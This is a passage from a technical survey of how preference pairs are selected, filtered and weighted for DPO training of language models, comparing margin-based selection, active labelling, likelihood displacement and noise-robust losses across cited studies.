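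The advantage of selecting small-margin pairs held across three rounds. In each round, Yang and colleagues took the smallest-margin pair for each of 10,000 prompts and kept the 5,000 with the smallest margins. The policy improved in every round, whereas with random selection it improved for a round or two and then got worse. The reference model stayed fixed throughout, so the implicit margins reflected everything the policy had learned since supervised fine-tuning.

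These results might be worse with human annotators, who would label very close pairs less consistently than PairRM, the synthetic labeller, which applies one fixed standard. The main evaluation also used PairRM, so a policy could score well merely by learning PairRM's preferences. A second evaluation with GPT-4 guards against this, but it doesn't show how well the method works with noisy labels. Yang and colleagues also counted every label as equally expensive, although close pairs can take people longer to judge.

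Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, applied a similar idea to pairs that already had labels. They measured the implicit margins with a separate Llama-3 model that had been through several rounds of DPO, and kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on these pairs. Length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates were:

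| Dataset | Lowest 10% of margins | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

The lead over random selection is about one point, less than the standard error of a single win rate, but it appears in all four datasets.

The theoretical justification is weaker. Qi and colleagues argue that a small margin means a large gradient, but the gradient weight depends on the margin of the policy in training, not that of the model used for selection. Their argument also leaves out negative margins, which they call undesirable because the policy then prefers the response labeled as worse. Yet their method ranks pairs by signed margin, so it selects the pairs with the most negative margins first.

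### Combining the two margins

Huang and colleagues combine the explicit and implicit margins in a score they call alignment potential. In the equation from which DPO is derived, the term $Z(x)$ cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so the ideal policy's implicit margin equals the explicit margin. The distance that the current policy still has to cover on a pair is therefore

$$\big|\,\Delta r - m\,\big|, \qquad \Delta r = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

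DPO only pushes the implicit margin $m$ upwards, so training on a pair whose margin is already too large is no longer useful. This suggests ranking pairs by $\Delta r - m$ instead of its absolute value.

However, that score strongly favours wrong labels. The noisy pair described earlier, with an explicit margin of 6.2 and an implicit margin of −5.5, scores 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7. That is nearly seven times the dataset's average, so this pair would be among the first to enter training. Huang and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each margin before subtracting:

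$$M = |\Delta r| - |m|.$$

The noisy pair now scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. In a separate test, GPT-4 re-judged the top 10% of pairs that each version of the score selected from a dataset. It agreed with the reward model's labels notably more often when the score used absolute values.

The absolute values have a drawback. If the label in that example had been right, the pair would have corrected a serious mistake, but its score would still be 0.7. As the policy improves, however, a label that contradicts it is more likely to be wrong, so the absolute values are a safer choice in later rounds than in early ones.

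In the example with six responses, alignment potential avoids both bad choices:

| Selection rule | Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Weight | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | A over F | 7.5 | 8.20 | 0.0003 | −0.70 |
| Smallest implicit margin | A over B | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.495 | 0.38 |
| Highest alignment potential | A over C | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.475 | 1.90 |

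A over C has the highest score of the 15 pairs. The reward model rates A clearly higher than C, but the policy has hardly learned this difference.

But this choice depends on the scale of the two margins. Multiplying all the reward model's scores by 1.3 changes the selected pair to A over E, with a weight of 0.07, and doubling them changes it to A over F. The choice also depends on $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the ranking becomes the same as ranking by explicit margin, and when $\beta$ is very large, the pairs with the smallest implicit margins come first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer has to tune this setting. One way to avoid tuning it is to require a minimum explicit margin and then take the pair with the smallest implicit margin among those that pass. This method doesn't need the two margins to share a scale, and with a minimum of 2 points it also selects A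 over C.

Huang and colleagues tested the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, using it to select 40% of a dataset of about 60,000 pairs. Compared with training on a random 40%, training on the selected pairs raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma, and the Arena-Hard score by 4.7 and 7.1. Selecting by either margin alone also helped, but less.

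They then added 10,000 pairs to an initial 10,000. Some came from prompts that a language model had rewritten, much as in Ye and colleagues' method, and others from ordinary UltraFeedback prompts. On Arena-Hard, the benefit for Llama depended on the loss function. SimPO, a variant of DPO, needs no reference model and uses the average log probability per token instead.

| Pairs used for training | DPO | SimPO |
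|---|---|---|
| Initial 10,000 only | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| Plus 10,000 from ordinary prompts, no selection | 35.0 | 28.5 |
| Plus 10,000 rewritten, large explicit margin | 31.4 | 32.6 |
| Plus 10,000 rewritten, high alignment potential | 35.4 | 34.6 |

With both losses, selecting pairs by alignment potential worked better than selecting them by the explicit margin. But with DPO, unselected pairs from ordinary prompts did nearly as well, so most of the DPO gain came from having more data.

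Huang and colleagues also prove that always training on the pair with the largest remaining distance takes less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. The proof gives every response its own adjustable parameter, assumes exact preference probabilities, and uses $|\Delta r - m|$ instead of the alignment potential. It supports looking for unlearned preferences, but it leaves out the label noise that made the absolute values necessary.

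### What happens to the score after a reset

Selecting pairs by implicit margin fails at the start of a round if the developer has just reset the reference model to the current policy. Every implicit margin $m$ is then zero, so $M = |\Delta r|$, and alignment potential is the same as the explicit margin. In the example, alignment potential would pick the pair A over F, as best-and-worst pairing does, and all 15 pairs would tie for the smallest implicit margin.

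The simplest solution is to keep an older model for measuring margins, even if training uses the new reference. The policy from before the first round is a natural choice. Margins measured against it show that the current policy has already learned to prefer A to F, even though resetting the reference has restored that pair's weight.

Huang and colleagues instead replace the implicit reward with the one from SimPO, $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. This reward is never zero in practice, but it measures how probable the response's tokens are under the policy, on average, and not how much preference training has changed their probability. A small margin therefore shows that two responses have similar average probabilities per token, but not necessarily that the policy has yet to learn which one is better.

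A third option is to train a copy of the model briefly on a small sample of pairs and use the resulting margins to select pairs. *Less is More* does this with a small model, but selects the pairs with the largest margins.

### Evidence for large margins

*Less is More* argues for selecting pairs with a wide margin between their scores because labels are noisy. Suppose people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, and errors flip 20% of the labels. The observed preference falls to 74%, and the score difference that fits it in the Bradley-Terry model falls from 2.2 to 1.0. A model trained on these labels learns a weaker preference than people have. Errors in the labeller's scores rarely flip a pair with a wide margin, so selecting such pairs counteracts the weakening. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the DPO loss itself ignores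 the strength of a preference.

The selection method uses two sources, a reward model and a small Llama-3.2-3B model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. It converts each source's signed margin into a rough probability that the label is right, setting very low margins to 0 and very high ones to 1. For two sources with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the combined probability is

$$\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

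If both sources give a probability of 0.9, the combined probability is 0.99. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.2, it drops to 0.69. The model trains on the pairs with the highest combined probability.

The main test trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways from three datasets. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the figures are win rates:

| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
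|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Largest explicit margin | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Largest implicit margin | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Both margins combined | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| The whole dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Selecting pairs with large margins worked well when the implicit and explicit margins were both large, but selecting by either margin alone failed on at least one dataset. Choosing the largest implicit margins did much worse than random selection on summaries, and choosing the largest explicit margins did slightly worse than random on dialogue. Training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins did severe damage on every dataset. The training loss on those pairs fell as quickly as on the pairs with the most positive implicit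 margins, which shows that DPO can learn bad preferences as easily as good ones.

The method also helped when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained over three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. Keeping only the best 5,000 pairs per round gave a final length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 48.49%, compared with 44.51% for all 20,000. Many pairs were therefore better left out, even though each paired the best and worst responses according to a strong reward model.

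Training on the selected pairs worked better with a lower $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$ instead of the usual 0.1, training on 3,000 of them matched training on the full dataset, which was 20 times larger. Suppose the shifts of the chosen and rejected responses differ by 50. The implicit margin is 5 at $\beta = 0.1$, which gives the pair a weight of 0.007, but 0.5 at $\beta = 0.01$, which gives it a weight of 0.38. A lower $\beta$ thus lets the policy keep learning from pairs that would otherwise have almost no weight.

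Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, offer a theoretical argument for pairs on which the reward and the policy both show a large gap in the same direction. They prove an upper bound on the size of the DPO gradient during training. Part of the bound is proportional to

$$1 - \mu\gamma\kappa,$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of possible pairs with large gaps, $\mu$ is how often the developer samples such a pair compared with random selection, and $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.8$, this factor is 0.84 for random selection and would be 0.68 if the developer sampled large-gap pairs twice as often.

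But the theorem allows only $\mu$ below 1, which means sampling these pairs less often than random selection would. At $\mu = 0.5$ the factor rises to 0.92, so the theorem as stated doesn't support the advice. Even with larger values of $\mu$, a small gradient wouldn't show that the policy is well aligned, because a dataset of pairs the policy has already learned, such as A over F, has a tiny gradient from the first step. The formal condition also ignores the signs of the two gaps, so it includes pairs on which the policy and the labeller strongly disagree.

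### Why the advice conflicts

The studies use the implicit margin for two purposes. The policy's own margin on a pair reflects what it has already learned, so a small margin means there is more to learn. Margins from a different model can be used to check the label, which is probably right if the margin is large and positive.

| Study | Source of the implicit margin | When measured | Pairs it favours |
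|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The policy, against a fixed reference | Before labelling | Small margin of either sign |
| Huang and colleagues | The policy's average log probability | After labelling | Small margin of either sign, with a large explicit margin |
| *Less is More* | A small model trained on 2,000 pairs | After labelling | Large positive margin, with a large explicit margin |
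| Qi and colleagues | A separate model after several rounds of DPO | After labelling | Lowest margin, including negative ones |

A large explicit margin is compatible with either purpose. The studies contradict each other most clearly on negative implicit margins. Both used UltraFeedback, but Qi and colleagues found pairs with negative margins useful, while *Less is More* found them very harmful. The small model in *Less is More* had learned from UltraFeedback itself, so a strongly negative margin meant the label conflicted with the general pattern of that data. Qi and colleagues' model had learned its preferences elsewhere, and they kept the lowest 10% of pairs, compared with about 3% in *Less is More*. These differences may explain part of the conflict, but neither study tested this. Until someone does, a developer should have a second labeller check strongly negative pairs before training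 on them.

It is also unclear how well another model's margins can substitute for the policy's own. *Less is More* found that the margins of 1B and 3B models from the same family were strongly correlated, which suggests that a smaller model is good enough for checking labels. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate parts of a dataset and trained both resulting models on the same three sets of preference pairs. One set produced the highest win rate for one model and the lowest for the other, so different policies can need different pairs. Relying on another model's margins is therefore riskier for deciding what a particular policy still has to learn than for checking labels.

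### Choosing pairs before paying for labels

Active selection means using a model's predictions to decide which pairs to label. It matters most when people provide the labels, since labelling all eight responses to a prompt costs much more than comparing two. Research from 2026 suggests that uncertainty alone is a poor basis for choosing pairs.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine selection methods on responses from 30 openly available models. A reward predictor estimated each response's quality and its own uncertainty about that estimate. The selection method chose two responses, a judge model labelled them, and the predictor learned from the new labels before the next batch. They then used the finished datasets to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and, separately, to train reward models. Gains are in points:

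| Selection method | Responses labelled per prompt | Gain from DPO, four benchmarks | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The last method adds an allowance for uncertainty to the predicted quality gap and picks the pair with the largest total. It did as well as labelling all 30 responses, with one-fifteenth of the labels. Using 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by this method or a similar one trained a better policy than using 60,000 pairs chosen at random.

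The most uncertain comparisons were about as useful as random pairs for training a reward model but worse for training the policy. A developer who uses the same labels for both may therefore want some of each kind. These results favour a large explicit margin, but they provide little evidence about what the policy has already learned, because its own responses were never among the candidates. Large gaps were also easy to find because the 30 models differed greatly in ability.

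Lin and colleagues use the policy's gradients instead of its margins. In the earlier notation, they score a pair of responses with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ by

$$\sqrt{(g_1-g_2)^{\top}\, V^{-1}\, (g_1-g_2)}.$$

The matrix $V$ accumulates the directions of the pairs selected so far, so the score is the length of the pair's update direction, with a discount for directions that earlier pairs already cover. The method first scales each response's gradient to length 1 so that response length doesn't drive the selection. Because the score doesn't use the implicit margin, it still works just after a reset. However, two equally good responses with very different wording can also score highly, so the score doesn't filter out near-ties.

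In each round, Lin and colleagues labelled 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs. Across two tasks and three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, their method generally gave higher average rewards than the alternatives. This result is less convincing because the same reward model supplied the labels and measured the rewards. They also note that selection methods perform more alike with larger models and noisier data.

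One alternative was an older method that sends the labeller the pairs with the largest implicit margins. On Llama-2-7B, it did well in the first round and then fell behind. Lin and colleagues suggest that a policy's confident preferences are often wrong at first, so labelling them corrects mistakes. Later, most are right, and the labels only confirm what the policy has learned. This is a reason to shift from pairs with large implicit margins to pairs with small ones as training goes on.

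Oh and colleagues tested the same older method and found that active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs. The method chooses pairs with large implicit margins, so their result is evidence against that choice but not against choosing pairs with small margins. The method did help when training Gemma-2B for harmlessness. With one of the reward models, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but didn't change with active selection. This benefit was much smaller with stronger models.

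### Dividing the labels between rounds

A developer with a fixed labelling budget also has to decide how much of it to spend in each round. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of dividing 30,000 prompts over three rounds, always choosing the smallest implicit margins. The last two columns are win rates against GPT-4's responses:

| Prompts per round | Judged by PairRM | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
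| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.06 | 12.05 |
| 10,000 in each round | 19.57 | 13.11 |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.41 | 13.49 |

They slightly favour using more of the labels early, because a better policy after the first round writes better responses for the later rounds. But an even split scored best with PairRM, and the GPT-4 figures have a standard error of about 1.2 points. The experiment gives some reason not to save most of the labels for the end, but it can't show which of the other two plans is better.

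A fixed schedule also doesn't adjust to how quickly the policy learns. Before each round, the developer can label a few hundred pairs and count how many have both a clear explicit margin and a small implicit margin, measured against an older reference model. If few do, labelling more pairs of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the rest of the budget is better spent on new prompts or other sources of responses.

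## Removing near-ties and wrong labels

The pairs a model can still learn the most from often have the least reliable labels. In preference data, a false negative is a rejected response that is at least as good as the chosen one. If the rejected response is better, the label is wrong, and if the two are equally good, the pair is a near-tie with no correct order. These false negatives come mainly from errors in close comparisons, unlike false negatives in text retrieval.

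### How often a close pair gets the wrong label

The Bradley-Terry model gives the error rate directly. If the true scores of two responses differ by $\Delta$, the labeller prefers the worse one with probability

$$\sigma(-\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}.$$

In the table, the third column applies the $1-2\varepsilon$ rule for randomly flipped labels, and the last shows how often the majority of three independent labellers is right:

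| True gap | Wrong labels | Share of the update that survives | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 10% | 57% |
| 1 | 27% | 46% | 82% |
| 2 | 12% | 76% | 96% |
| 4 | 2% | 96% | 99.9% |

A developer who selects for hard pairs also selects for wrong labels. At a gap of 0.2, the average update is about an eighth as strong as at a gap of 2.

No analysis of single labels can reliably identify the reversed ones among close pairs. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) consider someone who knows the true gap $\Delta$ and has to decide from one label whether the annotation was honest or reversed. If both are equally likely beforehand, even the best guess is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, which is 45% at a gap of 0.2. Identifying every reversed label among $n$ pairs requires gaps on the order of $\log n$, which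 is 11 for a dataset of 60,000. Close pairs therefore need either a second opinion or a method that tolerates wrong labels.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Random labelling errors weaken the update but don't change its average direction, whereas consistent errors do change it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, the better response is the longer one in half of them, and 100 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, the chosen response is still longer in about 500 pairs. If every error favours the longer response, the chosen response is longer in 600. The policy is then trained on a 60:40 preference for length, and collecting ten times as much data labelled the same way would not change that ratio.

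*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) draws on a theoretical result that a policy can keep relying on irrelevant features even with unlimited data from the same source. By contrast, a labeller's tendency to favour the first response does little lasting harm if the order is random. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that different error rates for the two positions reduce to a single rate because the order of a pair is arbitrary.

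Real labeling errors also depend on the content of the pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that annotators make more mistakes on long or hard-to-read responses. They cite an earlier finding that a 10% increase in flipped labels can reduce the win rate by 30%. A single error rate for the whole dataset would be too low for pairs of long responses that are close in quality, which are common in later rounds.

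### Why similar pairs can lower the chosen response

Close pairs can do damage even when their labels are right, because training on them can cause likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of this effect. The shift is harmless if the lost probability goes to paraphrases of the chosen response, but it can also go to responses with the opposite meaning.

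They showed this with single-token responses to prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on one such prompt lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

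A language model scores each possible next token using a vector for that token. Apart from a shift common to all tokens, a DPO step changes each token's log probability in proportion to the inner product of its vector with the difference between the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. Suppose the chosen token "No" has the vector (−2, 1), the rejected token "Never" has (−3, 0), and "Yes" has (2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1), and its inner products are −1 with "No", −3 with "Never" and +3 with "Yes". "No" therefore gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both, because the subtraction cancels the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share.

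For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score. The model reads the prompt and a response, and computes a vector at each position just before it predicts the next token. Let $H_c$ be the sum of these vectors for the chosen response and $H_r$ the sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2.$$

This is the earlier expression for the change in the chosen response's log probability, $\|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r$, with the sign reversed and sums of vectors in place of gradients. A high score therefore predicts displacement, and computing it takes only a forward pass. The score is an approximation because its derivation treats the vectors as if training could move each one freely, and sets many coefficients to 1 on the grounds that they were mostly positive in practice.

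To test it, they ranked the pairs in two datasets by CHES score, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles from lowest to highest, and trained three models separately on each subset. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by severity of displacement. Training on low-scoring pairs raised the probability of the chosen responses, while training on high-scoring pairs lowered it sharply. Neither the number of edits between the two texts nor the inner product of their final vectors predicted displacement. The inner product is close to the similarity that Wang and colleagues tracked across rounds, which is another reason not to use that similarity as an alarm.

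The raw score depends on response length. If $H_c$ has norm 1, $H_r$ has norm 2 and the cosine between them is 0.8, the score is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. If $H_r$ has norm 1 instead, the score is −0.2. Longer responses usually have sums with larger norms, so high-scoring pairs tend to have long rejected responses. Removing pairs with high raw scores would keep pairs with long chosen responses and teach the policy to write long responses. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised score for filtering.

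### The safety experiment

The most striking result came when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. The models already refused most of the requests, so on over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals. This is much like a late round of iterative training, when the policy has learned the main behavior and its samples differ only in detail.

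DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, although the training was meant only to teach refusal. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. Adding a term that directly raises the chosen response's probability also prevented the fall, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

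Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so wrong labels were not the cause. The pushes from near-ties would cancel, as argued earlier, if each pair appeared in both orders. But a dataset normally contains each pair in only one order, and the policy can fit that order by making both responses less likely.

Discarding 85% to 95% of the data is a large loss, and Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following. In the safety data, most low-scoring pairs had one refusal and one non-refusal. A developer who already has a refusal judge could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only pairs of that kind.

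Pairs of similar responses can also be useful. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that two independently written responses differ in too many incidental ways. Its method uses a language model to revise the losing response, with the winning one as a guide, and pairs the revision with the original. Such a pair isolates the difference that matters, but it would probably have a high CHES score, so a strict filter would remove it.

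### Changing the loss to prevent displacement

Several fixes from 2025 and 2026 keep the similar pairs and change the loss. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found pairs in UltraFeedback whose chosen and rejected responses were both "Female." On 71.4% of test-set pairs, the gradients of the two responses had a positive inner product, so lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowered that of the chosen one.

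Yang and colleagues' loss multiplies the rejected response's shift by a factor $f$ below 1. In the earlier example with gradients of length 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, ordinary DPO lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 0.6 and increases the margin by 1.8. With $f = 0.6$, the chosen response's log-probability rises by 0.04, but the margin increases by only 0.84. Because protecting the chosen response reduces the margin gain, they recommend keeping $f$ close to 1.

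Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that training can bring the DPO loss arbitrarily close to zero just by lowering the rejected response's probability. They replace that probability in the loss with a mixture of the policy's probability and the reference model's, so pushing the policy's probability towards zero lowers the loss by only a limited amount. They prove that if the policy's share of the mixture is $\lambda$, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. The proof applies to a single pair and assumes that the loss falls at every step.

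They also criticise the more common repair, which adds an imitation term for the chosen response. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a coefficient of 1, that term pulls on the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, and keeps pulling after DPO's weight has faded. Meta used a smaller coefficient of 0.2 when training Llama 3. It also excluded formatting tokens that both responses share from the loss, because including them led to repetitive or abruptly ending text.

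*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, which suggests that whole-response scores are too coarse. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty behind DPO and derives a condition that any replacement must meet to resist displacement, but doesn't prove that the condition is sufficient. *ACPO* (2026) finds the same displacement in models that handle images, where the chosen response's implicit reward rises briefly and then falls, and reduces it by holding that reward steady.

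None of these repairs corrects a wrong label. If the chosen response is actually the worse one, a loss that keeps its probability from falling reinforces the error. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise treats pairs with small margins and pairs with corrupted labels as related but separate problems.

### Discarding weak preferences

The simplest way to filter pairs is by the labeller's rating of how much better the chosen response is. For Llama 3, annotators rated each preference on four levels, and Meta trained only on pairs they rated "significantly better" or "better". This is sensible because the weakest preferences in Meta's Llama 2 data were the hardest to reproduce. But it also removes small, real improvements, such as a corrected detail in an otherwise good answer, and these make up more of what a policy has left to learn as it improves. Llama 3's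 annotators could also edit the chosen response to improve it further, which widens the gap between the two responses without discarding the prompt.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a score gap below 1 point. They first trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three ranges of gap, and the policy got worse as the gap narrowed. Their remedy was to use DPO only on pairs above a threshold and then fine-tune on the chosen responses of the rest:

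| Training | Length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| Fine-tuning for gaps below 0.5 | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| Fine-tuning for gaps below 1 | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| Fine-tuning for gaps below 1.5 | 3.80% | 2.61% |

Fine-tuning on the closest pairs, about a tenth of the data, gave a better length-corrected win rate than discarding them. This may be because imitating either response is useful when both are good, even if the label means little. But the benefit vanished when the threshold rose to 1, and the best version scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard, at 16.6 against 20.4.

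The remedy is also less promising for on-policy pairs. UltraFeedback's responses come from other models, so the policy can learn something new from them. When Geng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own responses, it got slightly worse. It is probably better to discard near-ties that the current policy wrote itself.

### Pairs that are too difficult for the policy

A wide score gap doesn't guarantee that the policy can learn the pair. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by splitting the dataset in half, training a model with DPO on one half, and computing the loss on the other. They repeated this until every pair had three measurements from models that had not trained on it. A high loss means the preferences a model learned from other pairs contradict this pair's label. Models learned the pairs in much the same order across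 40 runs that varied the model and training data, so a pair's difficulty isn't specific to one run.

Gao and colleagues found that removing the hardest pairs helped four models on two datasets, and that training in order from easy to hard added little beyond that. Larger models could use more of the data. On a dataset of 7,000 pairs, the best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model. The researchers conclude that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. Swapping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, which they take as evidence that wrong labels are not the main reason these pairs hurt training.

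That test can miss wrong labels, because swapping every label in a group makes the labels more accurate only if more than half were wrong. If 30% of the labels in the hardest group were wrong, swapping would make 70% wrong, even though the original errors might be why the group did harm. Swapping doesn't help with near-ties either. The dependence on model size is better evidence that some hard pairs are sound, since a larger model shouldn't benefit from wrong labels.

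The size of the benefit is uncertain too. Gao and colleagues report gains of 9% to 16% in AlpacaEval win rates over DPO. When Pang and colleagues ran the method on Llama-3-8B, the uncorrected win rate rose from 16.77% to 30.43%, but the length-corrected rate fell slightly, from 9.37% to 8.85%. On the instruction-tuned version, the length-corrected rate dropped to 3.25%, far below DPO's 19.53%. A cut-off that suited the first policy may discard pairs that a better policy could learn from, so developers who use this screen should retune the cut-off in each round.

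### Second opinions and swapped labels

Asking more labellers costs more but adds information. If three independent labellers have to agree, 69% of pairs with a true gap of 2 are kept, and almost all of their labels are right. At a gap of 0.2, only 26% are kept, and 35% of those still have the wrong label. Requiring agreement therefore works mostly by removing close pairs rather than correcting their labels, and it also discards almost a third of the clear pairs. Judge models that share a bias will also give the same wrong label, so a panel should combine different kinds of labeller.

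The policy itself is a tempting second opinion because its implicit margins cost so little. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the policy orders 90% of pairs correctly, with independent errors. It then disagrees with 180 labels, of which 90 are wrong and 90 are right:

| What the developer does with the 180 disputed pairs | Pairs left | Wrong labels left | Correctly labelled pairs that contradict the policy |
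|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 1,000 | 100 | 90 |
| Swap their labels | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Drop them | 820 | 10 | 0 |

Swapping the labels that the policy disagrees with corrects 90 and spoils 90 others. Dropping those pairs instead leaves 820 pairs, 10 of them wrongly labelled, but removes every pair that could have corrected the policy's ordering. Filtering with an outside judge that is equally accurate, and whose errors are unrelated to the policy's, leaves the same number of pairs and wrong labels, but about 81 of the remaining pairs still correct a mistake by the policy. The policy's disagreement is therefore better used to choose which pairs to send to a second labeller than to decide which to delete. Swapping a label makes sense only when the new evidence makes it more likely than not that the original was wrong.

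### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Instead of removing pairs, a developer can change how strongly the loss reacts to them. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss at implicit margin $m$, and suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong. Label smoothing mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

Robust DPO subtracts it instead and rescales the result, so that the average over random errors equals the loss on clean labels:

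$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Xu and colleagues use the likelihood of the observed label, $-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$, with a separate $\varepsilon$ for each pair. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gradient weights are:

| Implicit margin | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | Likelihood of the observed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
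| −5.5 | 0.996 | 0.896 | 1.121 | 0.031 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Label smoothing hardly reduces the weight of a label that the policy strongly contradicts. It mainly stops the margin from growing past 2.2, where the pair's weight reaches zero. Robust DPO gives contradicted labels even more weight than DPO, and relies on the extra weight it gives correct labels to cancel the errors on average. It needs an estimate of the error rate, for which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 5% to 20% for most human annotation. Only the last loss comes close to ignoring a label that the policy strongly contradicts, but it also ignores correct labels on the pairs the policy gets most wrong.

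Just after a reset, all margins are equal, so each of these losses that uses one error rate for all pairs scales every pair by the same factor. These losses can begin to separate good labels from bad ones only later in the round. Xu and colleagues estimate a separate error rate for each pair. After a warm-up period in which the policy learns the general pattern, they base the estimate on the pair's response lengths, how predictable the texts are under the policy, and the implicit margin.

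Luo and colleagues go further and let the loss reverse a label. They first run ordinary DPO, then divide the margins by a robust measure of their spread and keep every pair at full weight unless the policy contradicts its label beyond a set cut-off. The weight falls beyond the cut-off, and a pair that the policy contradicts strongly enough trains it in the opposite direction. The win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it exceeded that of DPO trained on the unflipped labels.

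Consistent errors remain a problem because reversing every label and every reliability weight leaves the method's objective unchanged. The initial DPO run therefore determines which labels count as mistaken. If the labeller usually favours long responses, that run learns to favour them too, and the method may treat correct labels favouring shorter responses as mistaken.

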